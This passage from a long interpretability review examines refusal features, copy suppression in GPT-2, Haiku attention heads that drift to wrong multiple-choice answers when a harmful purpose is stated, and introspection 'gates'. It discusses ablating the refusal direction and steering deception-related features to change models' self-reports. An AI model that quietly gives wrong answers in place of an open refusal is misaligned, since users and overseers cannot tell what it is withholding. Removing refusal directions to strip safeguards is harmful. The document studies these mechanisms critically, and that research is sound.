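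The type of fact may matter too. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that a model can easily produce a plausible value for any name, even an invented one, when it represents the relation with a simple linear rule. In Haiku, this would strengthen the features that promote an answer, so the can't-answer features might fail to outweigh them even when uninhibited.

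### Models that register a gap and answer anyway

A signal for missing knowledge doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that only 2 of 2,520 answers from the Bielik models included "I don't know", although the models' activations distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly. The misfire account doesn't explain made-up answers in these models. In Haiku, something inhibited an available refusal, whereas in Bielik the signal seems to be only weakly connected to refusal.

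Llama 3.1 8B has a related gap between what a probe can detect inside the model and how the model responds. On a standard set of 3,369 questions, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also abstained on about 27% of the answerable ones, so in this test its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question was answerable. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further along the "unanswerable" direction than those it declined.

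Many of the unanswerable questions are subjective or hypothetical, and a thoughtful reply to one of those can avoid making a false claim. These figures therefore don't mean that Llama invents facts three times out of four. The probe may also be responding to how speculative a question sounds.

### How harmful requests differ

Haiku refuses a harmful request only when something in the request activates its features for harmful requests, whereas its can't-answer features are active unless something inhibits them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It declined because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, though it would advertise either product alone. Since the danger comes from mixing them, the model had to connect the two products before it could refuse.

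Lindsey and colleagues also looked at connections between features across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, are active mainly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed more general features for harmful requests, which are active mainly in conversations with an assistant. These general features then feed refusal features in later layers. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that post-training connects them. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are separate in other models. Across graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features regularly influenced the refusals and fell into loose groups, so it is unlikely that a single yes-or-no classifier controls refusal.

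### What the two kinds of refusal share

The two kinds of refusal could begin differently and still use the same later components. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares them using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, and another makes a similar request about a real but sensitive target. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, that the model should answer. The researchers tested chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

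For each kind, they averaged the difference between the activations on refused prompts and on their controls. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between them. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine. If two unit vectors have cosine c, the projection of each onto the halfway direction is

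√((1 + c) / 2),

which is 0.92 when c is 0.70. Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

The choice of prompts may have increased the overlap. Because each pair shares a template, some questions about fictional targets ask for things like a person's phone number. A model might decline such a question partly for privacy reasons, even if the person doesn't exist. Asking which sport Michael Batkin plays doesn't raise that concern, so a refusal direction derived from questions like that might be less similar to the one for safety.

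A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on the component the two kinds share, while knowledge refusals rely more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable.

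A simpler possibility is that the classifiers trained on knowledge refusals learned to detect unfamiliar names, because a classifier uses whatever best separates its training examples. This would explain why they were at least 94% accurate on knowledge refusals but poor on requests about real targets. A shared refusal signal may have been present without the classifiers using it, in which case the asymmetry is weak evidence of how much the model relies on that signal.

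The paper describes refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism, and features in the last layers then specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule. These late features seem to affect the wording. The final-layer direction that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal promotes words about availability for knowledge refusals, and words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. But a model has to register that a name is unfamiliar before this can cause it to refuse, and in Gemma 2 2B the features for unknown names are most selective around layer 9, well before the end of the network. The late features are therefore more likely to put the reason into words than to determine whether the model refuses.

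## How attention heads suppress an output

A component of a model can also suppress a word without the model refusing. The most complete account of such a component describes an attention head that suppresses repeated words in GPT-2 Small, an old base model with no safety training. A more recent study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes attention heads that stop selecting the right answer to a question when the user has stated a harmful purpose.

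### A head that writes against repetition

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10, or L10H7. Both numbers count from zero, so the head is in the second-to-last layer. Earlier researchers had noticed that it lowers the logit of the correct answer on several narrow tasks, which is a strange thing for a trained component to do. McDougall and colleagues explain it by a general operation, copy suppression, which has three steps:

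1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from the current token to the earlier occurrence of the predicted one.
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the predicted token's logit.

The main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Words that have appeared once in a text tend to appear again, and the earlier layers favour "love". At the token "and", the residual stream therefore has a large component in the direction that raises the logit for "love". This causes L10H7 to attend to the earlier word "love" and lower its logit.

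Suppose that before L10H7 acts, the logits are 12 for "love" and 11 for "war". If these were the only options, "war" would have a probability of 27%. The head lowers the logit for "love" to 9, which raises the probability of "war" to 88%. It can do this without any information about the proverb and without representing "war".

The same operation hinders the model when repetition is correct. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the missing last word should be "John", which already appears in the text. Other heads copy the name to the end of the sentence, and L10H7 lowers its score, though not enough to change the model's top choice. A researcher who looked only at sentences like this would conclude that the head's role is to suppress correct answers.

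### Checking the account against the weights

The score that sets a head's attention from the current token to an earlier one is the dot product of a query and a key:

score = (W_Q x_current) · (W_K x_earlier)

Here x_current and x_earlier are the residual streams at the two positions. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and from each earlier position the head writes

output = (attention weight) × W_O W_V x_earlier.

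All four matrices are fixed after training, so McDougall and colleagues could calculate what L10H7 would do with every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

The first test measured which logits head L10H7 lowers most when it attends to only one token. For 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell furthest. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", and seeing one of those hardly changes the chance of seeing it again. In real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

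One test of attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 used a query built from the direction that predicts a given token and compared it with the keys of all the tokens. In 95.72% of cases, the same token's key scored highest. A head that simply attends to similar tokens could also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them. But when the query represented a token the model had read, L10H7 favoured the matching token much less, which suggests that the head does respond to predictions.

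These calculations use much simpler inputs than a real residual stream. McDougall and colleagues therefore ran the model on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and stripped the head of everything their account doesn't mention. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They scored the result as

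share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed.

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. D_kept compares the original model with one in which L10H7 can only suppress copies. D_removed compares it with one in which an average replaces the head's whole direct effect, which is what the head adds to the logits directly, rather than through later components. If D_removed were 0.100 and D_kept 0.023, the account would explain 1 − 0.023/0.100, or 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where removing the head made the most difference.

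Few results about refusal have been tested this broadly. For example, the eight heads that Tan identified in Gemma 2B no longer controlled refusals when the prompts were more varied.

### What the 76.9% leaves out

Part of L10H7's 76.9% score reflects how much the filters let through for any late head. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same filters to other heads in the last three layers, the filters preserved more than half of the effect of many of them. L10H7 still scored highest, so copy suppression fits it best.

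The test also uses the head's real attention weights, so it checks that the important tokens are ones the model was predicting, but not that the prediction determines how much attention each one gets. When the researchers recalculated attention using only the direction that predicts each token, the share explained dropped to 25%. Including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary brought it back up to 61%. Something else in the residual stream evidently helps to set the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents. They examined 57 of the worst failures, and in 39 of them the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They suspect that the calculation is missing real cases of copy suppression there, and that the head isn't doing a different job.

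Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's effect when measured by the change in the model's average prediction error, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether for better or worse. The first figure is higher because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

The word "copy" is also slightly too narrow, because the most suppressed token is often only related to the one the head attends to, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a whole group of related tokens.

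The basic description still holds, but it is a much better guide to the direction of L10H7's effect than to its size. The researchers say they can't explain precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses in different contexts.

### A head that seemed to favour the truth

L10H7 also appeared to help GPT-2 stick to the facts. Researchers gave the model prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and found that strengthening L10H7 and a few similar heads made it more likely to answer correctly. One interpretation was that these heads suppress claims that conflict with what the model has learned. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that copy suppression predicts the same result, because the prompt contains only the false answer.

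The two explanations make different predictions when the statement in the prompt is true. A copy suppressor should still suppress it, but a head that suppresses falsehoods should not. Campregher and colleagues found that the heads suppress true statements too. Truth had seemed relevant only because the earlier prompts always included a false answer and left out the true one. They also found that the strength of the effect depends on the subject, especially in larger models, so even a copy suppressor may not suppress all copies equally.

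McDougall and colleagues suggest a few reasons why training might produce such a head. Models may learn to copy crudely at first and later develop the head as a correction, or the head may serve to reduce overconfidence. GPT-2 Small is normally slightly overconfident, but removing the head's direct effect makes it underconfident overall.

The order of events in training gives some support to the first idea. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested saved versions of the Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model temporarily preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. After 1,000 more training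 steps, that share had risen to 85% and the model was recovering. Putting the fully trained head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap to the final model's performance. In two larger Pythia models, the same change closed between 41% and 68% of the gap.

This head resembles L10H7 but may not be the same kind of component. Dahiya and Blondin chose it because removing it hurt performance, and they show that it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. They don't show that a prediction from earlier layers triggers this suppression, which is what makes L10H7 a copy suppressor. They also don't explain why copying develops first.

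### When the rest of the model compensates

Copy suppression can make ablation experiments underestimate how much earlier heads contribute to an output. Suppose some heads copy "John" and add 3 to its logit, and L10H7 then subtracts 2, for a net gain of 1. Ablating the copying heads removes the 3 they added, but it also removes the prediction that L10H7 was suppressing, so L10H7 now subtracts 0. The logit therefore falls by only 1, a third of what the copying heads contributed. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation.

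McDougall and colleagues measured this compensation in GPT-2 Small by ablating the three main heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They compared each later head's contribution before and after the ablation. L10H7 and a second suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation. This figure doesn't measure how much of the loss caused by the ablation the model recovered.

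Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in normal runs but start copying the name after the ablation. The copying heads normally reduce the backup heads' attention to the name and increase the suppressing heads' attention to it. Ablating the copying heads therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and the suppressing heads attend to it less, and both changes raise the logit for the correct name.

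What triggers the backup heads and the suppressing heads isn't fully understood, but it isn't only the predicted name. If it were, removing the direction that predicts "John" from the copying heads' output should have the same effect as ablating those heads, but it made little difference to most backup heads. For the suppressing heads, that direction mattered slightly less than the rest of the copying heads' output.

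Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct next token's logit with how far that logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected and made a better prediction than before.

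Some of the repair requires no component to respond at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length, as part of layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The new value S′ is then smaller than S, and everything that remains counts for slightly more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

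If the original logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scaling therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

They also found individual MLP neurons that behave like L10H7. These neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head wrote, and cancel less when that head is removed. On the tokens where one Llama 7B head mattered most, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved change with the prompt, so no fixed set seems to do the repair.

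The scaling effect is a side effect of arithmetic, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases will turn out to be side effects too, though they say they first assumed something like a model protecting itself against damage. The backup heads copy names in the ordinary way on other text, so they may be heads that do a job when no earlier head has done it, rather than spares.

### How a harmful purpose changes an answer

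In Haiku, attention heads seem to suppress answers in a different way. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) covers 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Haiku usually still chose an option, but often the wrong one. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

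With two options, 48.1% accuracy is about what guessing would give. A model that consistently withheld the right answer would score close to zero. Accuracy alone can't show whether Haiku withholds the answer on half the questions or whether something interferes with its choice on all of them.

The explanation starts from how Haiku answers such questions normally. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining where a head attends, which the attribution graphs for Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan had taken as given. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, and the attention score then splits into a contribution from every pair:

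score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ mᵢⱼ + terms for bias and error

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current token (the query side), kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier token (the key side), and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head's weights connect them. If mᵢⱼ is negative, the pair lowers attention to the earlier token.

When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, "correct answer" features are active on 1945. At the end of the prompt, other features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Certain heads have a positive connection between these two kinds of features, so they attend to 1945 and carry forward the letter B. Kamath and colleagues could change Haiku's choice by moving the "correct answer" features to another option.

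Anthropic considered three places where a harmful purpose might disrupt this process and found evidence against two, which left the attention scores. The first was the model's representation of which option is correct, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, although its overall activity was lower. The second was a later component that might replace the heads' correct choice with a wrong one. This didn't fit because the heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option.

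There the researchers found a negative connection between key-side features that are active on harmful phrases, which they call "harm detection", and a query-side feature. They call the query-side feature "refuse and redirect" because in other text it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, the connection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no connection to the "correct answer" features, so it doesn't reduce attention to an answer just because the answer is correct.

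Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the correct option normally has an attention score of 5 and the incorrect one a score of 2. The harmful statement activates the refusal feature, and harm-detection features are more active on the correct option because the user could misuse it. This pairing of features lowers the correct option's score by 4 and the incorrect one's by 1. Both now have a score of 1, so the head attends to them equally. This resembles Anthropic's finding of similar attention to both options, often with slightly more on the incorrect one. It also makes accuracy near 50% less surprising.

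### Restoring the right answer

Anthropic tested the explanation by changing the features involved.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Harmful purpose added | 48.1% |
| Same, with "refuse and redirect" reduced | 93% |
| Same, with "harm detection" increased on the incorrect option | 81% |
| Same, with "harm detection" reduced on the correct option | No consistent recovery |
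| Base model, harmful purpose added | 100% |

The 93% is the most convincing result, mainly because the researchers got it in two ways. They reduced the refusal feature everywhere, and they also changed it only where it enters the queries of some middle-layer heads. The first change could have restored accuracy for many reasons, such as making Haiku more compliant in general, but the second can affect the answer only by altering where those heads attend. However, the comparison with random pairs concerns the strength of the connection and doesn't show how often reducing an unrelated feature would also help.

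The two results for harm detection are harder to reconcile. In Haiku, increasing harm detection on the incorrect option restored accuracy to 81%, but removing it from the correct option didn't restore accuracy consistently. In the invented example, removal should work at least as well. Increasing harm detection on the incorrect option might change its contribution from −1 to −4, so the correct option would win with a score of 1 against −2. Removing harm detection from the correct option would instead give it a score of 5 against 1.

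Anthropic suggests that many features across many layers may represent harm. Reducing one would then leave the others in place, while increasing one may be enough to make an option look harmful. That would explain the asymmetry, but it also means that the refusal feature responds to more than the features the researchers identified. They report that it also interacts with the error terms, the part of the residual stream that their features fail to capture. The harmful purpose clearly acts through attention in these heads, but it is less clear what marks the correct option as harmful.

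The base model's perfect score suggests that post-training causes the behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know whether post-training built the connection or started using an existing one. Ferrando and colleagues suggest the latter for unfamiliar names.

### One rule about tokens, one about harm

L10H7 suppresses a word by attending to it and lowering its logit, whereas the heads in Haiku suppress an option by attending to it less, so they don't carry its letter forward. In Anthropic's account, no component has to lower the correct letter's logit directly, so a search for components that do could miss these heads.

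The two accounts also differ in what they assume. The conditions for copy suppression are that the model is predicting a certain token and that the token appears earlier in the text. Anyone can check both on any passage, and stating them doesn't require a word like "harm" or "truth". It is still unclear what else affects the head's attention, and the account may or may not escape the regress objection, but L10H7 itself doesn't have to judge anything. In Haiku, the step inside the head is just as mechanical, since a negative number lowers a score. But explaining why that number appears on one option and not the other depends on features labelled "harm detection" and "refuse and redirect". Researchers chose those labels by looking at the text on which the features are active, and they didn't trace how the model computes the features.

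The labels may also be too specific. Anthropic found that the refusal feature has a similar negative connection to a feature for users who list medical symptoms. That second feature is active when someone wants a diagnosis and Haiku tells them to see a doctor. Symptoms aren't harmful phrases, so the heads may follow a more general rule, such as attending less to whatever the model is about to avoid. Harm may have stood out because all 129 questions involved it. Campregher and colleagues separated truth from copying by putting true statements in the prompt. A similar test for Haiku would use questions whose answers it avoids for reasons other than harm.

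## Features that hold back reports about a model's own states

Chat models usually deny having thoughts or feelings. Two studies report features that seem to keep a model from claiming otherwise. In the study of Gemma 3 27B, the researchers control the internal state they ask about, so they know when a denial is wrong. In the study of Llama 3.3 70B, the model is asked whether it is conscious, and nobody can check its answer.

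### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some Claude models answered yes and named the concept. Macar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* to look for the components behind such reports in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model with 62 layers.

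They made vectors for 500 concepts. For bread, for example, they took the activation at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They told Gemma that they would inject a thought on half the trials, then added four times the vector at layer 37. A judge model decided whether each reply claimed to detect an injected thought and whether it named the right concept.

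Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of the trials that had one and on none of the trials that didn't. The rate varied by concept, from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk.

Naming the injected concept isn't very surprising, since adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Detecting the injection is more interesting because the prompt is the same with or without it, so the answer can differ only if something in the model responds to the changed activations.

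### From the injected vector to "No"

Macar and colleagues first tested whole layers. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from uninjected runs lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. No attention layer had much effect.

They then used transcoders to divide the MLPs into features and ranked the features by how strongly they push the first token of the reply towards "No" and away from "Yes". They call the top 200 "gate features". In ordinary text, the highest-ranked one, L45 F9959 (feature 9959 in layer 45), is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it was most active when nothing had been injected. Its activity fell as the injected vector got stronger, whether or not the researchers reversed the vector, so a graph of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

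A transcoder feature can't produce this shape from the injected vector alone, because its activation only rises in one direction. The researchers propose an earlier stage of "evidence carriers". Each carrier becomes more active as the activations move in its own preferred direction, and this lowers the gate's activity. Suppose the gate is at 10 without an injection. One carrier responds to positive movement along some axis and another to negative movement, and each lowers the gate by 2 per unit of movement. Moving 3 units either way then leaves the gate at 4. With enough carriers, almost any large disturbance would lower the gate's activity and make the model less likely to answer "No".

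| Intervention | Trials on which Gemma claimed to detect an injection |
|---|---|
| Gate features in injected runs reset to their uninjected values | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Gate features in uninjected runs given their injected values | Rose to at most 25.1% |
| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" reset in injected runs | No meaningful change |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers reset in injected runs | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% |
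| Evidence carriers in uninjected runs given their injected values | Rose to about 10.5% |

Macar and colleagues also tested the link between the two stages. For six concepts, ablating all the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the gate feature L45 F9959, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating features with only weak connections to the gate had little effect.

Some of these results are unsurprising given how the researchers selected the features. They chose the gate features for promoting "No", so turning them back up should produce more denials. They chose the carriers partly because their weights lower the gates. But this selection did not guarantee that an injection would turn the gates down, or that 200 features would account for most of the detections. The carriers are much less specific, since a set of 441,000 features may include most of what the injection disturbs.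 The activity of L45 F9959 is also only weakly correlated (−0.228) with whether Gemma will report a particular injection.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that transcoders only approximate the original model and that a judge model may misread replies. They avoided both problems by adding a vector at one of ten token positions and having the model answer with the position or "none". In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, they found sets of 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports any position. This need not conflict with the Gemma 3 27B results, where no single head mattered, because a group of heads can matter even if each one is dispensable, and the tasks differ. The study is stronger evidence for a gate in general than for the particular features in layer 45.

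### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma 3 27B often claimed to detect an injected thought, but its claims had no connection to whether there was one. It made them on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one.

Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers both made many false claims. The model began to tell the two kinds of trial apart only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. When the researchers repeated this stage themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they chose the preferred answers at random, the difference was 0.6 points.

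The upside-down V is also much weaker in base Gemma, which suggests that the gate develops in post-training. But the researchers analysed both versions with a transcoder trained on the chat model, so the weaker pattern may partly reflect a poorer fit to the base model. They also found no important layer 45 MLP in the base model when they ran the layer tests, which don't depend on the transcoder.

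The gate resembles the can't-answer features in Haiku, which are also active unless something inhibits them.

### Removing the refusal direction

Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the refusal direction from the activations at every layer. They had found this direction in the usual way, from harmful and harmless requests. They injected the concepts at strength 2 here because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection of the injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

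The gate feature, L45 F9959, kept its upside-down V-shaped curve after the refusal direction was removed, and the layer 45 MLP was still the most important component. If the gate were only the refusal signal, removing that signal should have flattened the curve, so the two seem to promote "No" separately. The gate's contribution depends on whether the researchers have injected something, while the refusal direction's contribution may be much the same on every trial.

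Here is how that could work. Suppose Gemma answers "Yes" when

8 − gate − denial

is above 0, where denial is a constant 5 from the refusal direction. The gate is at 10 without an injection and 4 with one. On an injected trial, the total is 8 − 4 − 5 = −1, so the answer is "No". Removing the denial term raises the total to 4, and the answer becomes "Yes". On an uninjected trial, the total rises from −7 to −2, so the answer is still "No". The totals for the two kinds of trial are 6 apart before and after. Real totals vary from trial to trial, so removing the denial term would also push some uninjected trials above 0.

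The separation may be less complete than this. Some evidence carriers were less closely related to detection after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so the altered model may partly use other signals.

### A better detector or a lower threshold

Macar and colleagues conclude that refusal normally hides Gemma's ability to detect injections. The 53-point rise seems to support this, but Gemma may just have become more willing to answer "Yes". That would increase the rates of both correct and false reports of injections, and both did go up.

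Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each trial gives the model some amount of evidence for an injection, that the amounts follow a normal distribution, and that the model answers "Yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Injected trials have more evidence on average. If both kinds of trial vary equally, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

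d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. The distance d′ measures the model's sensitivity and does not change when the threshold moves. With the refusal direction removed, d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45, or about 1.81.

The original model's sensitivity is harder to calculate, because z(0) is minus infinity. An observed rate of 0% doesn't mean that the true rate is exactly 0, and the answer depends heavily on what it is:

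| Model | Detection rate | True false-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 |
| Original | 10.8% | 0.01% (assumed) | 2.48 |
| Original | 10.8% | 0.1% (assumed) | 1.85 |
| Original | 10.8% | 1% (assumed) | 1.09 |

Macar and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it matters for their conclusion. If the original false-alarm rate was about 0.12%, a lower threshold would account for the whole gain. If it was 1%, removing the refusal direction also made Gemma considerably better at telling the trials apart. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.12% would take about 2,500 independent control trials with no false alarms.

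The observed 0% also depends on the trial number in the prompt. It comes from trials numbered 1 to 10, but the researchers found that "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma report an injected thought about apples.

The assumption of equal variation is also doubtful, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. If the evidence varied 1.5 times as much on injected trials as on uninjected ones, a lower threshold would explain the whole gain only if the original false-alarm rate was about 0.006%. An observed rate of 0% can't rule that out either.

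Some independent evidence supports treating language models this way. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models that judged whether texts were written by AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where neither condition was saturated, while sensitivity changed reliably in only 3. The study changed the prompt and not the activations, so it doesn't show that removing a direction has the same effect.

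Tests on four other models don't show whether removing the refusal direction improves sensitivity or only lowers the threshold for reporting an injection. In all four, removing it widened the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, while removing a random direction generally didn't, so the effect seems specific to refusal. But lowering the threshold can widen this gap even if sensitivity stays the same. With sensitivity fixed at 1.81, lowering the threshold until false alarms rise from 0.12% to 7.3% widens the gap from about 11 to 56 percentage points. Comparing the log-odds of "Yes" on injected and uninjected trials would be more informative, because it would show how well each model separates the two at every threshold.

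If removing the refusal direction left sensitivity unchanged, part of the hidden-ability account could still be true, namely that Gemma had the information all along and reported it too rarely. But the refusal direction would then have been holding back false reports as well as true ones, and removing it would not have improved the underlying detector.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that sensitivity can increase. They found signs of an injection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even when the model denied one, and these signs weakened in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Under the same equal-variance assumption, a lower threshold could explain this only if the original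 false-alarm rate was below one in a million.

### Evidence against a simple bias towards "Yes"

Another objection is that the injected vector pushes the model towards "Yes" whatever the question is. In one of several tests of this, Macar and colleagues computed a direction that separates the concepts Gemma usually detects from those it usually misses. When they replaced a detectable concept's coordinate along this direction with that of a missed concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything else in the vector lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%, so no single direction is responsible for detection.

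They also subtracted one detectable concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. A vector that only pushed towards "Yes" should push towards "No" when reversed, so that push alone would not explain both reports. Resetting the features that most promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect, as the table of interventions shows.

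These results count against a bias that comes from one direction in the injected vector. They don't rule out a more general bias, because the proposed circuit can itself produce one. If almost any disturbance turns down features that promote "No", and those features aren't specific to questions about injected thoughts, the model should also answer "Yes" to some other questions. Lindsey found no increase in "Yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer is obviously no. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) mostly found the same in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, but they found many more false "Yes" answers to absurd questions closer to the subject of injected thoughts.

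The position task avoids most of this problem because the model has to name one of ten positions instead of answering "Yes", and a general willingness to report something doesn't help it pick the right one. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B named the right position on 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Even a model that detects injections accurately may not be distinguishing them from other unusual inputs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may be responding to anything unusual, as the evidence carriers would also be expected to do.

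### Claims of conscious experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep its focus on the act of focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious, which nobody can check. While it answered, they steered two to four sparse autoencoder features at a time from a set labelled as related to deception and roleplay. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them (z = 8.06).

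The researchers argue that if the claims were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made them more common. They say the result, taken at face value, suggests that the model may be performing when it makes the denials. On TruthfulQA, the model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the same features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, which the researchers take as a sign that the features track honesty in general.

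The TruthfulQA result doesn't establish that suppressing features for deception makes Llama more honest, because there is no score for the unsteered model. Amplifying those features could have produced the whole difference by making Llama's answers worse. The published t statistic of 6.76 also doesn't fit the averages, since 817 paired true-or-false scores with those averages would give at least 8.5, but the difference is large in any case.

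Suppressing the features may instead weaken a trained habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues tested this by steering the same features on prompts for violent, sexual and other content that models learn to avoid. With the features suppressed, average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is evidence against a broad loss of trained restraint, but weaker evidence against a small loss, which might change an answer that the focusing prompt had already made likely and leave other refusals intact. The researchers accept that they can't rule out such a partial effect.

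Another possibility they raise is that Llama is imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. In that case, we wouldn't expect roleplay features to be active during the claims. The feature labels may also be misleading. One of the features concerns instructions to conceal that one is artificial, and some replies under amplification describe a machine that keeps up an illusion of awareness. Amplifying such features could lead the model to produce text about machines pretending to be conscious, which would include denials of consciousness.

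Here too, the replies under suppression may reflect a general bias towards "Yes", because the question invites that answer and the replies are mostly short affirmations. Asking Llama whether it is human, after the same prompt and with the same steering, would help to test this.

### Why a suppressed report need not be true

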